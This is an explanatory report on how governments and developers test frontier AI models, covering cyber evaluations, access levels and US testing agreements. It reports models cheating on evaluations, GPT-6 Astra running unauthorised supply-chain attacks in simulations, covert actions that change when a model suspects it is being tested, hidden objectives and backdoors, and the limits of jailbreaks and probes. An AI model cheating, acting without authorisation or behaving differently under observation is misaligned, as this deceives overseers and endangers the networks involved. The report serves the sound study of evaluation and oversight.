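# Government testing of frontier AI models and the development of tests with industry: access, methods and staff

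## Who tests frontier models and what testing takes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to test such models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. Developers, the companies that train the models, also test them, as do a few private evaluators. Governments depend heavily on the developers, who hold the models, devised many of the testing methods and employ many of the people who can use them.

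The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July. Once weights are public, anyone can copy the model and permanently remove its safeguards, as AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, points out. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, therefore had eleven days to find out how much Kimi K3 could help with cyberattacks, and they published an answer on the seventh day. CAISI (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. On average, it got to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models got to step 28.5. It turned none of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into full control of the target, while the strongest models did so with about 20.

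A week was enough largely because the tests already existed. AISI had built the simulated network months earlier, and Carnegie Mellon University had published the set of Chrome flaws. Even so, the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the estimate of the model's overall ability was less precise.

Testers of an unreleased model may get even less time. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research says outside evaluators often have 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, got four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard in the field.

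### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The step counts for Kimi K3 measure capability. Behavioural evaluations test what a model does without instruction. AISI found in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had authorised, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. A common measure of safeguards is how long experts need to defeat them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, for one generation of models and several hours for the next.

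Refusals hide ability, so a capability test works best with the safeguards off, while a safeguard test needs the product as the public will get it. Evaluation awareness complicates behavioural tests, because a model that can detect that it is being tested may act differently.

### One evaluation, step by step

AISI's hardest cyber test so far, Zero Energy, shows what the work consists of. AISI published the results in December 2026.

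Someone must first choose which harm to test for. In April, AISI had run Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through "The Last Ones", the 32-step network later used on Kimi K3. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, concluded that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between strong models. The question for the next test became whether a model could take over a reasonably well-defended company network without human help.

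Testing also requires tasks for the models to attempt. AISI spent five months building the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says that the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network imitates a firm doing sensitive research, with three separate systems of accounts and permissions and automated protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route to the goal. This is more realistic, but it makes failure harder to interpret, since a model might fail because it is weak or because there is no way in.

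Zero Energy is scored pass or fail, and to pass, the model must recover the scrambled password (the hash) of the administrator account in the research network. The Last Ones is scored by the number of steps completed, so partial progress counts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, a difference that a pass-or-fail score would mostly miss. To combine many tests into one number, CAISI draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together from the pattern of passes and failures. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a lead of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(*d*/400). If a model with an even chance of solving a task gained 400 points, it would solve that task about 91% of the time.

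The fourth step is to prepare the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It gave each one a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the target network, but no login, and told it only the objective. Choosing the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and these choices can change the result a good deal. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

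Running the test is cheap compared with the rest of the work. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the successful runs cost perhaps a few thousand dollars in total. Time limits testers more than money does. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so 12 such runs in sequence would take about three weeks. A tester with only a few days has to run many at once.

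Someone must then interpret the results, which is difficult for Zero Energy. An error in the network's setup let the models pose as machines already inside it, a position that an attacker would normally have to gain first. The test was also easier because AISI had switched off one of Windows' main password protections, for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. But AISI holds that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could have produced stronger results, which makes the scores a minimum. No one can calculate exactly how far these effects offset each other.

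Testers would miss such problems if they looked only at the numbers. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a cheating run can look like a success until someone reads what the model did. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent testing, gives the simpler example of an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake on the way, which a check of the booking would miss.

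The seventh step is to compare the result with a threshold, a level of ability set in advance that calls for some action. OpenAI has one for "Critical" cyber capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and in *Path to Astra* it judged that the model had. To meet the definition, a model must find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so a perfect score there supports that judgement but does not prove it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, wrote that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of UK company networks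 on their own.

Last comes the report, where testers decide how much to tell the developer, other agencies and the public.

| Step | Does it need the new model? | Know-how | Scarce people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the harm | No | What attackers want and can already do | Security and intelligence specialists |
| 2. Write the tasks | No; older models will do for trials | How real networks or laboratories work | Experts in the field, for months |
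| 3. Set the scoring | No | Measurement and statistics | A few |
| 4. Prepare model and harness | Yes, often with safeguards reduced | Elicitation, much of it in developers' hands | Engineers with frontier-model experience |
| 5. Run | Yes | Secure computing at scale | Few |
| 6. Interpret | Its transcripts, sometimes more runs | Telling ability from accident or cheating | Field experts and model specialists together |
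| 7. Compare with a threshold | No | Arguing from a test to a real risk | Senior specialists |
| 8. Report | No | What is safe and useful to disclose | Few |

The first three steps took most of the five months, and a government can finish them before any company hands over a model. But it cannot learn in advance how to get the best performance from a model that nobody outside the company has used.

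### The testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It describes itself as a startup in government with priority access to top models. It has no regulatory powers, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it has more influence within its government than its American counterpart has in Washington.

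That counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, and grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By November it had no permanent leader and, according to Associated Press, had stopped publishing its research. Transformer says its model reports officially stopped in June, but the Kimi K3 assessment came out in July, so the halt cannot have been complete at first.

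The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models itself, but the act makes developers of the riskiest models responsible for routine testing. It recommends but does not require that large developers bring in outside evaluators, according to NPR.

A few dozen private organisations worldwide evaluate frontier models. METR, an American nonprofit, studies how far models can work on their own. It takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, and says that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in deception by models. Some evaluators are security firms, such as Irregular. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the average success rate on one of the firm's sets of attack scenarios had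 risen from 27% to 59%.

Developers' own teams see a model first and can test it at every checkpoint (a saved state from training), but they also have a stake in the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and that public information rarely gives enough detail for outsiders to check the companies' work.

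### Four ways to divide the work

A government can test alone, using a model that anyone can buy or download. The Kimi K3 assessment comes close to this, but its conclusion that the model trailed the American frontier relied on a comparison with US models whose safeguards were off. The public versions of those models have safeguards on, so even an independent test may need companies' help to make such a comparison.

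A government can also run its own tests on a model that the developer supplies. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. It says developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

In co-development, government and industry jointly design a test's tasks, scoring or procedure. AISI and Microsoft announced a partnership in May 2026 that includes work on evaluating high-risk capabilities. The AI Consortium of NIST, the US standards agency, is a much looser example. It has about 280 members and a group devoted to testing, but FedScoop could find no public record of what the consortium had achieved (*NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*).

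The developer can also run the tests itself and have the government review the results, which is roughly the EU's default. This arrangement requires the least work from the public body's engineers, but the public body has to place the most trust in the developer.

Real cases mix these. Zero Energy tested OpenAI's models on a network built with SpecterOps, a security company. Industry help can come from a company other than the model's developer, and the two kinds of help carry different risks. A developer that helps design a test of its own model can shape what the test finds, or train the model on something close to the test.

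Governments may need to develop tests with companies because they have fewer resources, but it is unclear for how long. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says that CAISI lacks the companies' technical staff and computing power. Companies benefit too. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton says in the same article that the centre adds national security expertise to Microsoft's own testing. If the shortage is temporary, a government could learn what it needs from developers and then develop tests without them. Zero Energy gives some reason to doubt that it would be so simple. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, and two did. A public body that learns to build one good test may have to learn again within months, and each time developers will have had the new models longest.

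## What each level of model access lets an evaluator find

A developer decides how much access outside testers get to its model. This ranges from sending prompts and reading replies to doing nearly everything the developer's own engineers can, including reading the numbers inside the model as it runs and retraining it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the original case for giving testers more access. Until then, publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had used little beyond prompts and replies.

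A language model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers, called activations. The model uses the last set to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, then converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token. A tester with black-box access sees only the tokens. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers, such as the probabilities or a few activations, or limited fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output.

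Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing to judging a program without reading or changing its source code. A tester who sees only replies cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. Searching for harmful replies by trial and error is also inefficient, whereas gradients point towards inputs that make a model fail. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to compute an attack on a model with public weights, then trying the same text on the closed models. Outsiders can therefore sometimes benefit from white-box methods without the developer's permission, although an attack computed on one model may not work on another.

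### Access, information and time

Testers also need information about the model and time to use what they get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats model access, model information and time as separate things that a developer can give or withhold. The paper responds to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. More access, information and time should reduce false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where they overestimate one.

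They combine the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies before release; checkpoints; versions without refusals; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | Sensitive topics in the training data; system prompt; the model's tools and permissions; brief claims about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
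| AL2 | Fine-tuning on any data; choice of sampling method; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Tool configurations; sampling settings; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards any objective; the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data; design of the agent software; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

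AL1 already gives testers much more access than the public has. They can compare versions of a model with and without refusals, which removes one large source of false negatives. They can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which helps them tell a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or holds back. Twenty days is enough time to repair and rerun tests, which reduces both false positives and false negatives. But Charnock and colleagues think testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. Even with enough time, black-box testing depends on which prompts the testers think of, and it is unreliable at finding backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

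Fine-tuning is the main gain at AL2. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can bring it back. Testers who have tried this get a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do, which reduces false negatives. Token probabilities make measurements less noisy. If a model picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, a black-box tester's estimate after 100 tries would typically be off by four or five percentage points. A tester who can see the probabilities gets the figure from a single query. Noise can push an estimate up or down, so this helps reduce false positives too. The filters' responses show a tester whether an attack failed at the filter or at the model.

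AL3 lets testers look for problems that their prompts have not revealed. They can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or alter the activations directly (a latent-space attack). Some failures are easier to trigger with a latent-space attack, and a model that withstands one offers stronger assurance than a model that has withstood only prompts. Testers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and predicts whether some concept is present. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might pander to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it did not. If no probe can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model will not treat them differently. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists further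 techniques, including steering, in which testers add a direction to the activations and observe how behaviour changes, and searching for backdoors in patterns of gradients. Testers at this level also get full internal reports, which let them check the company's claims against its own transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 where a release decision depends on the result. They judge AL2 "clearly within reach" of developers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They also read AL1 as the minimum under the EU code, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than AL1 calls for. The levels are based on the researchers' own reading of a vague code and of what companies have made public, so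 a regulator could reasonably define them differently.

### What a clean result can rule out

If black-box testing finds no dangerous failures in *n* queries, the usual 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is about 3/*n*. Suppose the model fails with probability *p* on each query, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which gives *pn* ≈ 3.

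After 3,000 queries without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At a million similar uses a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes three million queries without a failure. For a cyber task that runs for hours, evaluators might manage only a dozen attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the test queries resemble real use. Attackers do not choose their prompts at random, and a backdoor's trigger may never appear in the sample. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Token probabilities help a little because they reveal unlikely replies, but only for prompts that testers have tried.

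Evaluation awareness is a worse problem for the bound. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *a* of the test queries. Only the remaining (1 − *a*)*n* queries are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the bound rises to 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). With 3,000 queries and no failures, the bound is 1 failure in 100 if *a* is 0.9, and there is no bound if *a* is 1. A tester who sees only replies has no good way to measure *a*.

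Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) bases its case on the problem that models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated during evaluations that they were being evaluated. Testers who can read the raw chain of thought can count such remarks, but they have to intervene to find out whether the suspicion changes behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If o3's behaviour without those passages is closer to its behaviour in real use, the 13.2% figure understates the rate of covert actions by nearly half.

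A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic used probes on the activations of Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its awareness in 0.8%. With a newer tool that turns activations into readable text, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which requires access to the activations, and some forms of misbehaviour became more common.

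Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results, which the figures do not quite support. If a model recognised 16% of the tests, spread evenly, the bound after 3,000 clean queries would only move from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 840. But there is little reason to expect an even spread. A scenario that tempts a model into serious misconduct probably looks more artificial than an ordinary request, so awareness may be highest in the tests that matter most. The probes could also miss cases of awareness. Apollo tests models for the leading developers before release and would itself benefit from deeper access, but the experiments show a real effect, which is large in o3.

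Apollo wants evaluators to have access to at least raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, intermediate activations and versions with reduced safeguards. Where a company suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get a version of the model that lets them do the same. This last demand is reasonable, because if a developer needs the technique to trust its own results, an outside tester without it is running a weaker test.

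### What deeper access adds in experiments

An auditing game tests the argument more directly. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, and others try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors with the model's weights and training data could uncover the objective, while a team with only API access (the interface through which customers send prompts) could not. This is good evidence that some facts about a model are very hard to discover from outside. But only one team was limited to API access, and the successful auditors had both the weights and the data, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

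Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, separately varied the access, data and compute available to a simulated auditor. The auditor is a probe, which takes whatever the auditor can see and predicts the answer to the audit question. Access starts with the model's output alone, then adds the scores or probabilities behind it, and then adds hidden layers (those between input and output) one by one, starting nearest the output. Data is the number of queries. Compute is the size of the probe, from about 500 to 200,000 parameters, and does not include the budget for running the model under test. The researchers ran each combination 64 times, changing the random starting point and the audit data, and drew curves through combinations that performed equally well. If a curve connects a combination with much access and few queries to one with little access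 and many queries, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

Goyal and colleagues first had the auditor measure a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The gap can range from 0 to 1. They trained 1,650 tiny classifiers on artificial data, with gaps of many sizes, and scored the probes on 253 classifiers that the probes had not seen. Each estimate used 4 to 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes of at least 10,000 parameters, and a bigger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because anyone with enough outputs can measure the gap. The benefit of a bigger probe is probably overstated, though, because part of it came from replacing probes that could barely work. The smallest probes had only one neuron in each layer, and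 with 100 queries they had to process 5,450 numbers.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute so that the prediction flipped while the model's confidence stayed about the same. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Adding the logit raised the score by an average of 0.08, then adding the last hidden layer raised it by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05, for a total of roughly 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a bigger probe rarely helped.

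The auditor needs more access here when the developer cheats more carefully. Goyal and colleagues also tested a careless version, in which the developer used the nearest input with the opposite prediction. The model's confidence on those inputs was so low that the auditor could detect almost every swap from the logit. A more determined developer could also try to fake the activations, but this would be harder because they would have to be consistent across many layers.

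The third task is closest to frontier testing. Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights and 24 to 72 billion parameters, along with replies from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest answers and lies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city, and an instruction hidden from the probe tells the model to be truthful or to deceive. The probes learned from 100 to 3,000 labelled conversations.

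The hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and every further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the data from 100 conversations to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The scores for the largest probes show how far data could stand in for access:

| Model | 3,000 conversations, no hidden layers | 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 3,000 conversations, one hidden layer |
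|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Data more than made up for the missing layer on Mistral, just made up for it on Gemma, and fell far short on Qwen. An auditor could not have known this in advance, so a rule about access that works for one model may be wrong for the next.

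Mistral also appeared to be the only model on which deeper layers helped, but the appendix suggests that this was an effect of compression. To keep the probes small, the researchers had reduced each layer's activations from thousands of numbers to 256. A simple logistic regression on the uncompressed layer nearest the output scored 0.994 on Mistral, and adding all the deeper layers raised the score only to 0.997. One layer may therefore be enough for this task if the auditor gets its uncompressed activations.

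These scores are for the kind of lie that the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other kinds, and the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a user with harmful intent asks a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject, and the model gives a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. This is among the lies in the study closest to what government testers worry about, which is a model that hides dangerous knowledge. The probes did no better than guesswork here, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. More access made them slightly worse in this setting, since they did best with token probabilities alone and scored lower when hidden layers were added. More training data also tended to lower scores on new kinds of lie. This is probably because the probes had learned details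 of the training set, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive, rather than anything common to all lies.

That result weakens part of the case for white-box access. Anthropic's probes for evaluation awareness are the same sort of tool, and they too might miss forms of awareness that differ from their training examples. Goyal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes of model internals were only slightly better than black-box methods at detecting deception. Activations clearly contain useful information, but testers cannot yet read it reliably in situations they have not prepared for.

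Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can partly replace one another, and that companies and auditors could negotiate over all three together. Charnock and colleagues say that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", but they disagree with Goyal and colleagues less than this suggests. They are concerned with backdoors and similar hidden flaws, and they accept that token probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period, because testers then need fewer samples. Goyal and colleagues find that substitution works well for detecting a fairness gap, unevenly for lies, and not at all for swapped answers when the auditor sees only predictions. Substitution seems to work when the outputs already contain evidence of the problem and the auditor only needs more outputs.

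The experiments are very different from a real evaluation of a frontier model. Two of the three tasks use classifiers with five inputs, and the third uses older models with public weights. The simulated auditors had labelled examples of lies, which nobody has for an unreleased model, and they could not choose each question based on the previous answer. The study did not vary access to weights, fine-tuning or training data, and none of its tasks measures a dangerous ability. A better method might also score higher with the same resources, so the scores are minimums. The study is useful mainly for showing that the access an auditor needs depends on the question they are asking.

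### Leaks, trade secrets and staff time

Developers' most serious reason to refuse access is that it could help someone steal or copy the model. An attacker can use token probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and may be able to recover some of the weights from activations and gradients. Testers also learn how to get past the safeguards, and that knowledge would be valuable to criminals if it leaked. A malicious tester could also use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan an attack.

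Trade secrets can leak even if no one copies a file, because an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Google objected to source code access on different grounds in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system", such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Goyal's fairness task partly supports it, but the swapped answers show that it does not always hold.

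Deeper access also takes staff time. Someone at the company has to set up the safeguards, answer questions and supervise the testers, and the people with the right experience are usually busy. A long evaluation can delay a release. If the company keeps working on the model in the meantime, the results may apply to a version that nobody will use.

Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access" to address the fear of theft. The model stays on the developer's servers, and testers run white-box methods through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. In one variant, testers write their code using a mock model, and the developer then runs it on the real one. Such an interface is hard to make both flexible and safe. A tester who receives the products of weights and activations might be able to reconstruct the weights, even without direct access to them. Cryptographic tools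 and secure enclaves (sealed parts of a computer that protect both sides' data) could help, but Charnock and colleagues say they are still too inefficient and cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

Testers can also work in a secure room at the company. There is a precedent for letting outsiders into sensitive sites, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site work the preferred format but considered it unfeasible in 2025. Evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access have since become a separate topic of discussion.

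The proposed legal safeguards come mostly from financial auditing: confidentiality agreements, rules against conflicts of interest, and penalties for breaking them. Casper and colleagues say a company's own employees may be a bigger risk than evaluators, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees. To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company appoint one person to deal with evaluators and that it follow a common standard, so it need not negotiate each evaluation from scratch.

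These replies address the risk of stolen weights better than the risk of leaked knowledge. A well-designed interface or a guarded room can make stealing the weights very difficult, but a tester who has found a way past a filter will remember it, and only a contract forbids them from sharing it. Companies have sometimes accepted that risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Evaluations also take staff time, though a modest amount for companies of this size, and that amount depends more on the length of the evaluation than on its depth.

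### Which questions need deep access

The access testers need depends largely on whether they want to show that a model can do something or that it cannot. If a model takes over a well-defended network, testers don't need its activations to show that it can, though someone should check the transcript for cheating. Such a test requires a version without refusals, the chain of thought and enough time, all of which are part of AL1. If the model fails with the same access, that could mean that it lacks the ability, that the testers used it badly, or that it held back. Fine-tuning helps to distinguish these explanations, so AL2 is a sensible minimum for any claim that a frontier model is too weak to be dangerous.

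Testers need only shallow access to answer questions about the public product. They can measure how long a jailbreak takes, or how often a model gives different answers to two groups of users, from outputs alone if they have enough. Seeing the filters' responses speeds up the work on jailbreaks.

Testers need access to a model's internals, or at least the ability to edit its reasoning, to find out whether it behaves the same when it does not suspect a test. They also need the internals to search seriously for backdoors, and they need the weights or the training data to have a good chance of finding a hidden objective. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, but testers cannot establish from prompts and replies alone how often it would do the same outside a simulation. White-box access would give them better evidence, though Goyal's results on unfamiliar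 lies suggest that a clean reading from a probe should offer little reassurance.

For most tests of cyber or biological ability, governments therefore need fine-tuning, several weeks of time and model versions with reduced safeguards, rather than the access that developers guard most closely. Where white-box methods matter, a public institute can practise them without permission on models with public weights, such as Kimi K3. It would still need the developer's agreement to use them on a closed model before release.

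## How governments gain and lose access

A government that wants several weeks of access to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards can ask the developer, pressure it, or pass a law. The United States asks and applies pressure, the European Union has a law, and the UK has relied almost entirely on asking.

### Voluntary agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five. By then it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

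The agreements have given testers much of what they need to measure dangerous abilities, including model versions with reduced safeguards. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters because judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon can require secret knowledge that officials cannot type into an ordinary commercial service. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Companies would struggle to find that expertise elsewhere, so they have a reason to cooperate.

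The developer still decides whether to give the government access, and how much. CAISI's announcement sets no minimum testing period, required level of access or penalty for a company that stops cooperating. The government can also change what it wants from the agreements. After the renegotiation, one stated purpose was to help officials understand "the state of international AI competition", which has little to do with safety. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that Congress has never formally authorised the centre. An administration can therefore rename it or redirect its work without a vote.

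### An executive order and a secret framework

The White House created a separate process a month later. Trump called off the first signing, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation, but he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The departments also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

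The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early to help them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

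The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The partners may get the model before the public does, so the government could have it for longer than 30 days before public release. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just above the 20 that Charnock and colleagues set as the minimum for even their shallowest level of access. But 30 days is the most the government can expect, and a developer could offer five. A draft that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14 (about ten working days), according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

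The order also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. It does not require access to models with reduced safeguards or to fine-tuning, which testers need before they can conclude that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The order leaves CAISI's role unclear. In May the centre described itself as the industry's main point of contact for testing. In June the White House put the NSA and agencies from two other departments in charge of cyber tests, and the signed order added the commerce secretary only to the list of people to consult.

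A White House official said that the framework was finished by its deadline at the start of August and that talks on next steps had begun, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still secret in September, when CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework, but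 the White House had not published it by mid-October.

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train models on published questions and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the rules about which models the framework covers, how long testing lasts and who can become a trusted partner. Without seeing the rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally, and a company outside the talks cannot tell what it would be agreeing to.

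### Who checks the NSA

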